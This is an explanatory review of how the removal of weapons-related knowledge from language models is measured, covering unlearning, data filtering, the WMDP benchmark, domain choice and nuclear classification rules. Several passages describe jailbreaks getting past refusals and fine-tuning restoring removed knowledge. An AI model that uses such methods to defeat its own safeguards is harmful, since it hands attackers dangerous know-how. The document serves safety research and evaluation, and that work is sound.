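# Evaluating the removal of hazardous knowledge from language models: choice of domain, restricted data and untested attacks

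## What removing hazardous knowledge means and how it is scored

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, most of it from the internet. A small part of that text could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are therefore the usual hazard domains, meaning fields in which some of the knowledge could help someone cause mass harm. Developers and academic researchers have tried to make models that lack the dangerous part of such a field and keep the rest. Evaluators can't inspect a model's knowledge directly, so they question the model or attack it and infer from its answers what dangerous knowledge remains.

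### Refusing and not knowing

A chat model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still be able to explain it. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and many also add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes back. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post from July 2026, acknowledges that these safeguards leave the knowledge inside the model unchanged.

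A model can refuse dangerous requests and still have related knowledge. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.6 with its production safeguards off correctly answered 90.0% of the biology questions on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. On a separate set of dangerous biology requests, the model's refusal rate was 100%.

The difference matters once somebody gets past the refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering what it would normally decline, and even good defences let some through. xAI found that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of the attacks in its standard set and 3.9% of those in another set, StrongREJECT, though neither figure is specific to biology. A user who gets through to a model that has the knowledge gets the benefit of all of it, whereas a model that never had it, or has truly lost it, can offer little. Removal affects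 only what the model has stored, however. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models with very little stored knowledge of this kind could still use it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### Unlearning and filtering

Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge. Its appeal is mostly cost. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) presents it as the cheap alternative, given that nobody can realistically strip all harmful text from a training collection beforehand. The developer needs a forget set, texts or questions that represent the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a method called RMU that shows how the two work against each other. Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

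total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's internal activations at one layer and a fixed random vector, scaled up, measured at each token (a word or piece of a word) of hazardous text. As training shrinks that distance, hazardous text comes to produce something like loud noise in an early layer, which the later layers cannot use. The retain loss measures how far the model's activations on harmless text have drifted from those of an untouched copy, and the weight α sets how much that drift counts. For biology, the forget set was research papers, including those experts had used to write the test questions, and the retain set was general encyclopedia text.

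Sources disagree on whether this removes knowledge or only hides it. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the paper, says that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model entirely. In the paper itself, Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Later evidence tends to support the second view. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that further training on the right material can often bring the knowledge back. Anthropic reports that an unlearning technique in its own comparison had only suppressed the knowledge, which a small amount of fine-tuning restored.

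Pretraining data filtering works earlier, by leaving hazardous documents out of the text a model first learns from. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls classifier-based filtering a promising way to reduce dangerous capabilities. The most detailed public account comes from O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, who trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. In one version of the pipeline, they dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In another, they used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

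The expense of filtering comes from training, which a developer must repeat whenever it changes what to filter. A company that wanted one model for vetted virologists and another for everyone else would have to train two. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding this by directing knowledge of each hazardous subject into its own removable part of the network during a single training run. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used it in any product. Ordinary filtering is already in commercial use, though the public learns little about it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had disclosed filtering hazardous biosecurity material for an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

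How much a removal has to withstand depends on how people access the model. Most of the strongest commercial models run on their developer's computers, and people use them through a website or programming interface. The developer can screen the traffic and can repair or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and change. Its developer cannot recall the copies or screen how people use them at home, so any protection has to be in the weights. Li and colleagues designed their unlearning for models that the developer serves, to be applied just before serving. When they tested the open-weight case with a method called CUT, further training on cybersecurity text recovered the lost performance.

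### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. It cost over $200,000 to build. In 2026, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* described it as a standard dataset for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

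Li and colleagues made WMDP because they were unhappy with the hazard tests of the time. Developers ran these privately and largely by hand, on specific tasks such as building a biological weapon from start to finish, or hacking well enough for a model to copy its own weights out of the company. A poor result on a few such tasks is weak evidence about all the other ways to misuse a model. Their stronger objection was that nobody outside the company could use a private test to develop a defence. A public test could not contain the dangerous knowledge itself, so WMDP is a proxy benchmark. Its questions cover less dangerous knowledge that Li and colleagues think correlates with the knowledge they could not publish.

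Each question has four answer options, one of them correct. In the standard setup, the software gives the model the question and options, with no worked examples, and records the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable. The model cannot refuse because one letter is always rated highest, so the format is a fair way to test for knowledge that refusal training might hide. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

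Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't consider a high-scoring model necessarily dangerous, because it may still be unable to put the facts together into a working plan.

The benchmark has two versions, each with its own unlearning method and results, and the two sets of results are not comparable. The Center for AI Safety announced a version with 4,157 questions and the method CUT. Of those questions, 1,520 cover biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry, subjects the makers chose by working out where a model might help an attacker. The version that Li and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 has 3,668 questions and the method RMU.

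### Working out the score

A low score on hazardous questions does not by itself show that only hazardous knowledge was removed, because a model that training had wrecked would also get 25%. Evaluators therefore report a score on questions that represent the forget set, which should be near chance, together with scores on general tests, which should not change. The usual general test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics, also with four options and a chance level of 25%.

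In the 4,157-question text, Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%. Since guessing alone earns 25%, the sensible measure is how much of the score above 25% went:

share lost = (before − after) ÷ (before − 25)

For biology, that is 36.2 ÷ 40.5, or about 89%. For MMLU, it is 1.5 ÷ 33.5, or about 4%. Dividing the biology drop by the full 65.5 would give 55%, making the removal look half finished even though the model was close to guessing. The same calculation gives less even results for the other tests in that text, with the last column worked out from the published scores.

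| Test (Zephyr-7B, CUT) | Before | After | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 89% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | all |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2% | 40.5% | 19% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 4% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 2% |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 12% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 34% |
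| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | all |

In the virology row, the model went from answering half the questions correctly to guessing, even though these are ordinary exam questions that a medical student should be able to answer. Virology is only one of 57 subjects, so the drop barely changes the MMLU average. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for RMU and attribute it to the retain set, because general encyclopedia text gives the method no way to distinguish introductory virology from hazardous virology. O'Brien and colleagues later addressed the averaging problem by reporting school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects unrelated to biology.

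Older unlearning methods did much worse, and their failures show why general ability needs more than one test. LLMU removed about 15% of Zephyr's above-chance biology score and 40% of its above-chance MMLU score. SCRUB removed 55% of the first and 20% of the second, but it also lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which rates how well a model holds a conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43. A model with that rating is unusable, and the MMLU score showed little of the damage. CUT left the MT-Bench rating at 7.20.

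The above-chance calculation can also mislead in the other direction, when a model starts out close to guessing. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a filtering experiment at Anthropic in which the unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP questions and the filtered one 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. The calculation is correct, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. The drop was therefore 2.9 points, with an error of ±0.4 points on each score, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the raw scores.

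The Zephyr figures date from 2024 and come from a small model. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as belonging to a "1.5T-scale" family, which is about two hundred times the size. The only larger model in the CUT results, Yi-34B, hints at how size may matter, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Yi-34B lost 88% of its biology score, nearly the same share as Zephyr, but it lost more in other areas, with MMLU falling by 3.9 points and ordinary computer security falling from 84% to 46%.

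O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knew no biology could get 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. So some of what Zephyr lost when its score fell to near 25% may have been skill at taking tests. To measure knowledge more directly, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the four options together. The software presents each answer separately and compares how probable the model finds them.

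Which defence worked better depended on the test. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering worked slightly less well than circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. On the other test, filtering worked slightly better, and the filtered models scored no higher than chance.

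## Choosing between biology, chemistry and cyber

Researchers who use WMDP rarely treat its three domains alike. A sensible choice among them depends on how much harm an attack could do, whether a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, how cleanly the dangerous knowledge separates from knowledge other people need, and whether models score far enough above chance for a drop to be measurable. The case for biology is strongest overall, although its dangerous knowledge is harder to separate than it first appears.

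### The threat models behind WMDP

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know.

In biology, the attacker starts with an idea for an attack, then repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning until the biological agent is ready for release. The questions concentrate on agents that spread between people and could cause a pandemic, though some cover agents that don't spread this way, such as anthrax. A cyberattack starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about the target. In weaponisation, the attacker finds a vulnerability and writes code to exploit it. The attacker delivers that code to the target during exploitation, and in post-exploitation tries to keep control without being noticed. For chemical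 weapons and explosives, the stages are obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, and deployment.

The questions cover these stages unevenly. In the 4,157-question version, 1,455 of the 2,225 cyber questions concern weaponisation and only 21 concern reconnaissance. Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponisation because it is often the hardest part of an attack. The largest group of chemistry questions, 130 of 412, covers the general properties of the materials, so a chemistry score depends more on ordinary science than the benchmark's name suggests.

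### Harm, and what holds attackers back

Biology is the strongest choice on severity, because a transmissible pathogen can go on spreading without the attacker, whereas a chemical weapon harms the people it reaches. In their assessment of extreme risks, Li and colleagues link biological weapons to a pandemic that could cause civilisation to collapse. They think cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could also be catastrophic, but less directly, by causing economic turbulence and political instability that might make war between major powers more likely. They give no comparable account for chemical weapons.

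However severe the harm, removing knowledge only helps if attackers need that knowledge and can't easily get it elsewhere. A common objection to removing biological knowledge is that materials and equipment are the real obstacle. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the obstacle remains. The second argument seems the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The third works only if some attackers would still get past the obstacle.

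The case for removing facts that are easy to search for is weaker because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who could give a model a search tool could also use it themselves. The case is stronger for knowledge that is hard to find or apply, such as how to work out why a laboratory experiment failed. Li and colleagues say that some of their biology questions test this kind of know-how.

Physical obstacles are prominent in the chemistry threat model. The attacker has to avoid large suppliers and work without a regulated laboratory, and a language model can offer advice about this but can't provide equipment. Cyberattacks face the fewest physical obstacles. The scarce resource is skill, because finding a vulnerability in a valuable target and writing the code to exploit it can take years. Once someone has packaged that code, far less skilled people can use it. In this respect, cyber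 is at least as good a choice as biology, provided that removing knowledge also removes the skill.

### Separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge

Cyber's main weakness as a target is that defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues give the example of software that detects unusual network activity. It can warn a power company of an intrusion, but an attacker who understands it can disguise an intrusion as normal use. They conclude that removing cyber knowledge might harm defenders as much as attackers.

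They were more optimistic about biology, where they thought some knowledge was mainly offensive. For instance, a model could lose the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures. They thought the biology and cyber questions were both useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but that the biology questions might be the most useful for reducing risk through unlearning.

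Their own results support this only in part. After they removed biology and cyber knowledge together from Yi-34B, the model lost 36% of its above-chance score on college computer science (from 67% to 52% accuracy) but only 10% on college biology (from 88.2% to 81.9%). The order reversed in the ordinary subjects closest to the hazards, where virology lost 91% of its above-chance score and computer security lost 64%. Removing biology damaged a narrower area, but the damage there was nearly total, so the resulting model would be of little use to a virologist.

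Li and colleagues also used the same method, CUT, to remove physics, law and economics, harmless subjects chosen because they seemed fairly separate from the rest of the MMLU exam. These tests show more clearly how much the choice of subject matters. Removing physics barely affected mathematics, which fell from 34.6% to 33.5%, though mathematics had little above-chance score to lose. Removing economics cut econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing law also removed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, where its score fell from 71.3% to 32.4%, a loss of 84% of the above-chance score.

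A clear boundary between subjects doesn't guarantee one between the texts that represent them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports trouble using the original WMDP forget and retain texts with most methods, especially in biology. The suspected cause is that the two collections differ in many irrelevant ways, so a method can do well on its training objective by using those differences to tell them apart and still fail at unlearning. The paper's remedy was to have another model turn both collections into questions and answers of the same form.

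Li and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge in chemistry but did not try to remove it. They were less sure that the reduction in hazard would justify the loss of general ability, though they ran no chemistry unlearning experiment to test this. Their caution is understandable because a large share of the chemistry questions are general, so a method that drove the whole chemistry score to chance would have to remove a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

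Later experiments suggest that removing hazardous knowledge can reduce general ability only slightly, at least on average. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied RMU to chemistry in Llama-3-8B as a comparison for its own method. The average on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 68.2% to 67.6%. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a method that changes only the parts of the network that seem to hold the targeted knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the chemistry score from 53.3% to 33.3%, while MMLU fell from 60.3% to 58.4%. Removing biology from the same model with the same method lowered MMLU slightly more, to 57.3%.

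These averages don't show whether removing hazardous chemistry knowledge also damages ordinary chemistry knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded the MMLU subjects related to each hazard from their average, and the overall average that Sadhu and colleagues report could hide a collapse in chemistry, just as the Zephyr average hid one in virology. We would need the scores on ordinary college chemistry before and after removal.

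### How far the score can fall

Removal of knowledge is measurable only if the model's score starts above chance. Zephyr-7B started at 65.5% in biology, 44.2% in chemistry and 42.9% in cyber. Guessing would score 25%, so these scores can fall by 40.5, 19.2 and 17.9 points before reaching chance. The possible drop in biology is more than twice that in either of the other domains. Biology also has the highest starting score in every other model for which Li and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues, or Sadhu and colleagues published starting scores in all three domains.

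| Model, before any removal | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% (40.5) | 44.2% (19.2) | 42.9% (17.9) |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% (51.3) | 54.4% (29.4) | 45.8% (20.8) |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% (56.6) | 59.7% (34.7) | 51.8% (26.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.5% (45.5) | 47.8% (22.8) | 46.4% (21.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3% (51.3) | 53.3% (28.3) | 47.7% (22.7) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.3% (55.3) | 56.0% (31.0) | 53.7% (28.7) |

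The first three rows come from the 4,157-question version, so small differences between those models and the rest mean little. Comparisons within a row are more reliable.

The number of questions matters too. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of Zephyr's score is 1.2 points in biology, 1.0 in cyber and 2.4 in chemistry, which has by far the fewest questions. If a method removed a tenth of the above-chance score, biology would fall by about 4.1 points, more than three standard errors. Cyber would fall by 1.8 points, less than two standard errors, and chemistry by 1.9 points, less than one. These comparisons are rough because asking the same questions before and after removal cancels some of the error. Complete removal would be obvious in any of the three domains, but chemistry is a poor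 choice for comparing two methods that perform similarly.

Unequal starting scores also distort results that combine domains. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and cyber scores by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. With Zephyr's starting scores from the table, the combined score is 55.4%. Reducing only the biology score to chance would lower it to 35.1%, while doing the same for cyber alone would lower it only to 49.6%. A method that left cyber knowledge intact could therefore look fairly successful.

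Some of biology's advantage may come from how the questions are written. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on biology by always picking the longest answer, and Zephyr's score can fall only 19.5 points before reaching that level. Their figure covers only biology, and the same trick might also inflate the chemistry and cyber scores.

Even a score with plenty of room to fall won't fall if the forget texts don't contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions. To check this, *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget texts for the longer words in each correct answer. It found at least one of these words for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cyber questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Word matching is a crude test, particularly for questions about a piece of code, whose answers may be specific to that code. Still, the gap suggests that when a cyber score doesn't fall,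 the reason may be the forget texts as much as the unlearning method.

### What later researchers chose

Tamirisa and colleagues used all three domains to test TAR, a method meant to stop people from restoring removed knowledge by further training, and it resisted most of the attacks they tried. Each domain needed its own forget set. For biology they used general text on cell biology and a public collection of biology questions and answers, for chemistry a private set of texts, and for cyber about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions. Because these forget sets differ so much, a better result in one domain may be due more to the texts than to the subject.

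O'Brien and colleagues worked only on biology, which they called a motivating example, and said their filtering method could apply to other domains. They suspect that filtering works much better for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. If so, it may not work equally well in every domain. Specialised virology is precise and rare in this way, but hacking is less so because much of the skill is programming, which appears throughout the training text and which developers want to keep.

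*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) focuses on viral proteins. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as chat models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The paper gives four reasons for studying these models: developers usually release them with open weights, they are small enough to modify easily, safety researchers have mostly ignored them, and someone could misuse them to help design new pathogens. Some developers already filter viral data. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

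Viral proteins also have a boundary that text lacks, because public databases label each protein with the organism it comes from. This let Maiwald and colleagues define nested sets, from all viruses and their close relatives down to influenza A alone, then filter at several of these levels and compare the results. The effect was still uneven and, as with the quiz scores, was largest where the unfiltered models had performed best. Most of the loss in predicting viral sequences fell on retroviruses, the family those models had handled best.

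Unlearning papers that use WMDP often leave out chemistry. Of twelve such papers from 2025 and 2026, ten report forgetting scores for biology, cyber or both, but not for chemistry. *EvoMU* (2026) covers only biology, and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) covers only cyber. The eight that cover both are *UnlearningSoup*, *SHRED*, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). The twelve papers are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the field leaves chemistry out.

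Where these papers introduce the benchmark, they name the subsets they use but don't explain why they omit chemistry. Habit is probably part of the reason, since the original paper set the pattern. The larger reason is probably that Li and colleagues assembled forget texts only for biology and cyber, so anyone who wants to remove chemistry has to find or write their own. The lack of chemistry texts can narrow a study. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* tests whether machine-written textbook passages can replace forget texts chosen by experts, and a fair test needs an expert set for comparison.

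Two of the twelve papers, *Forgetting That Sticks* and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), include chemistry. The second uses the WMDP questions themselves in place of the missing texts. It assigns 80% of each domain's questions to steps of the unlearning process and keeps 20% for the final test. The current version has 408 chemistry questions, which leaves about 82 for the test, so a score near chance would have a standard error of almost five percentage points.

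### Whether a quiz can still measure cyber risk

Li and colleagues warned that multiple-choice questions might miss hazards that appear only when a model carries out a whole task. That matters most in cybersecurity, where a model working as an agent can attempt an intrusion from start to finish.

A multiple-choice quiz does not measure the planning, tool use and recovery from failed attempts that a long intrusion requires. A low score is also less reassuring in cyber than in biology. Just as the filtered biology models could use an answer placed in the prompt, a hacking agent with internet access could look up software documentation as it worked. It could then test what it had read within seconds, whereas someone with a laboratory protocol still has to carry it out.

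WMDP's cyber section, however, tests reasoning as well as facts. Nearly half of its questions, 1,090 of 2,225, ask the model to interpret assembly code, program functions or network traffic. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes the benchmark as testing higher-level reasoning more than recall of memorised associations. This brings the test somewhat closer to real hacking, but it makes a falling score harder to interpret. A model might do worse because it has lost knowledge of attacks or because it has become worse at reading code, a loss that programmers and defenders would notice at once.

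There are still good reasons to keep cyber in these tests. A quiz takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, and Li and colleagues suggest that a high WMDP score should trigger more thorough evaluation. Unlearning can also lower the cyber score. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, which redirects Zephyr's internal activations, cut it from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell by less than one point.

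Testing on cyber can also reveal weaknesses that tests in the other domains miss. When Sadhu and colleagues applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, the model lost 82% of its above-chance score in chemistry, 34% in biology and 14% in cyber. Testing Qwen on chemistry alone would have greatly overstated how well the method worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, the losses in all three domains were between 65% and 71%, so cyber knowledge is not always the hardest to remove.

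Because defenders need cyber knowledge too, developers have reason to be careful about who receives a model without it, but this concern applies much less to testing. Li and colleagues propose that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users such as security professionals. Developers would then have to check who their customers are and what they intend, and the approach can't work for open-weight models. Evaluators could test how well the quiz reflects a model's ability to attack by running the same model on a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks, before and after unlearning. If the unlearned model scored near chance on the quiz but still got through the network, the removal would have done little to reduce the risk.

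## Why some hazard domains are hard to test in public

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows how to make a dangerous virus is to ask it and compare its answer with a correct one, which someone has to write down. If they publish the test so that other researchers can use it, anyone who wants to make the virus can read it too. Withholding the answers only partly helps, because a reader can learn from a precise question which step is difficult and which solutions experts take seriously.

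*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes this problem for software that measures how dangerous an open-weight model becomes after someone removes its safeguards. The ideal test would check whether the model's answers to harmful requests are accurate and usable. The paper reports no known benchmark of this kind and warns that publishing one could be a serious security risk. The software instead multiplies how often the model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a proxy such as WMDP, both of which are safer to measure. A model that complied 80% of the time and got 70% on the proxy would score 56%. The two numbers come from different questions, so the score can't show whether the model's answers to the dangerous requests were right.

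### Screening the WMDP questions

Before they had any questions to screen, Li and colleagues took advice from outside biosecurity experts and picked areas of biology where they thought publication would add little risk. Their questions on past biological attacks use information that was already online. Those on reconstructing viruses and obtaining pathogens rely mainly on knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find. They deliberately added nothing on how to release a pandemic pathogen beyond what the historical questions contain, so the benchmark covers little of one of the stages that matter most.

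Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. The questions then went through a three-step screening for sensitive content.

1. Experts in each field flagged any question they considered sensitive. They had no common definition to apply and relied on their own views of how an attack might happen. Li and colleagues dropped every flagged question immediately.
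2. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged whether each question in those domains was sensitive. Cyber questions did not get this extra check.
3. Outside lawyers helped to assess whether publication would comply with US export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and technical information about them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover many civilian goods and technologies that also have military uses.

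Export law can apply to a quiz because technical information can count as an export, and people abroad can read it on a public website. Li and colleagues report removing 122 biology questions as too sensitive, but they don't report whether the legal review led them to drop anything. The expert and legal reviews serve different purposes, because a fact can be lawful to publish and still help an attacker.

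### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level includes general biology and computer security, which a model should keep. The highest includes knowledge such as a recipe for making smallpox, and WMDP leaves this level out. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, which includes expert virology, in the hope that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose the highest level. To find suitable questions, Li and colleagues looked for three kinds of substitute for the highest-level knowledge.

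A precursor is knowledge that leads towards hazardous knowledge. "The WMDP Benchmark" gives the example of research on making existing pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, which it treats as a step towards developing new viruses. It predicts that unlearning this research would also remove much of the knowledge needed to develop new viruses.

Neighbours are questions that cover the same topic as the dangerous ones but are only just safe. Chemistry topics such as synthesis and procurement range from harmless to extremely sensitive, so Li and colleagues collected questions close to the boundary between safe and dangerous.

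A component is one part of something dangerous. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of infecting its target, and a test can cover each part separately. Many components have ordinary uses, so Li and colleagues chose ones that are mainly offensive.

These substitutes depend on different assumptions. Testing precursors suits human students, who usually have to learn the basics first, but a language model may have memorised an advanced result without them. Testing neighbours works only if unlearning spreads across a boundary that experts drew, and the model may not organise its knowledge in the same way. Testing components seems the most dependable when a model scores low, because a model that lacks the parts can't put them together.

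### What a shortage of questions does to precision

Every question that experts reject makes the test smaller, and a smaller test has a larger margin of error. On a test of n questions, about 95% of a model's results should fall within 1.96 standard errors of its true score p:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At chance level p is 0.25, so the standard error for the 408 chemistry questions in the current version is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 408), or about 0.0214. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.2 percentage points. A model that was only guessing would therefore usually score between about 21% and 29%.

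| Part of WMDP | Questions | 95% margin at chance level |
|---|---|---|
| All cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±1.9 points |
| All biology | 1,273 | ±2.4 points |
| All chemistry | 408 | ±4.2 points |
| Chemistry: synthesis | 78 | ±9.6 points |
| Chemistry: sourcing and procurement | 41 | ±13.3 points |
| Cybersecurity: reconnaissance | 20 | ±19.0 points |
| Chemistry: purification | 19 | ±19.5 points |

The margins of error for whole domains are small enough to show that a large amount of knowledge has been removed. Small categories are a bigger problem, because a model could score near chance on chemistry as a whole and still know the one stage an attacker is stuck on. On 20 questions, a model that guesses would usually get two to nine right, or 10% to 45%, so the test could not distinguish it from a model that knows a fifth of the subject.

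Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Li and colleagues would need about 1,800 chemistry questions to reduce the margin to two points, some 1,400 more than they have. WMDP cost over $200,000, or roughly $55 for each question in the current version. At that rate the extra questions would cost under $80,000, a small sum for a large AI company. The greater difficulty is probably finding people qualified to write and check them.

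Expert test sets can be small. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes one called World-class Biology, which has 70 open-answer questions on expertise that few people have. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error could be as large as 12 points either way for a model that scored about half marks, though partial credit would probably narrow it. But a model can't get a quarter of the open-answer questions right by guessing, as it could on a four-option multiple-choice test.

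Adding questions wouldn't fix all the problems that screening causes. The formula is meant for a random sample of the knowledge that evaluators want to measure, but the screeners deliberately removed the most sensitive questions. A score on ten thousand screened questions would be very precise, but it would cover only the knowledge that was safe to ask about.

### How much each domain can publish

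Biology has a large published literature, and Li and colleagues wrote questions using papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. A question about a published finding reveals no new research, but it may reveal that an expert thinks this paper, out of a great many, would matter to an attacker.

In chemistry, the general science is in textbooks, and the sensitive part is more often practical detail about making, obtaining or using a particular substance. Export controls can cover such detail, but they generally exempt information that is already public, so it is easier to write questions from published papers than from a specialist's own know-how. Biology differs only in degree, since the rules also cover some biological agents. That difference may still help explain why WMDP has three times as many biology questions as chemistry questions, though Li and colleagues don't give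 a reason.

Cybersecurity is the most open of the three. Source code, security tools and their documentation are mostly public, and Li and colleagues collected their cyber forget texts from the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers can also name many of their tests. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, two tests based on open-source software. The most sensitive information is often a specific unfixed flaw, but a test can use old flaws instead.

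Testing with open material is also difficult, because a model may have read the answer during training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that models can look more capable than they are when test questions resemble their training data. A well-known software flaw may have dozens of published explanations, and a model that has memorized one hasn't shown that it could find a new flaw.

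### Nuclear knowledge

WMDP has no nuclear questions, even though the White House order that Li and colleagues cite as a motivation lists nuclear and radiological weapons alongside chemical and biological ones. They don't explain the omission, but US classification law would have made such questions very hard to write.

The Atomic Energy Act has its own category of classified information, called Restricted Data. *10 C.F.R. Part 1045* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department document, explains that this system comes from a statute and operates outside the presidential order for other classified information.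 Information about the military use of atomic weapons that the Energy and Defense Departments have agreed to protect in another way is called "Formerly Restricted Data", but it is still classified.

Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, whoever produced it, whereas most government secrets are protected only after an official decides that the particular information needs it. *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, which deals with identifying Restricted Data, applies to people with authorised access and to anyone who might generate it. A physicist at an AI company could therefore, in principle, write a question whose answer was Restricted Data without having seen a classified document.

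WMDP's screening process would not work well under these rules. The experts who know where the boundary lies need security clearances, and they may be unable to tell an uncleared colleague why a question crosses it. Neighbour questions would be a particular problem, because a public collection of questions just inside the boundary would help readers work out where it is.

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of a company and a government working on this, and acknowledges that a private company would struggle to assess nuclear risk alone. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Government specialists attacked Claude models to see whether they would give out dangerous information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024),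 Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading model in a top secret environment before. Anthropic's account includes no findings about the models' knowledge.

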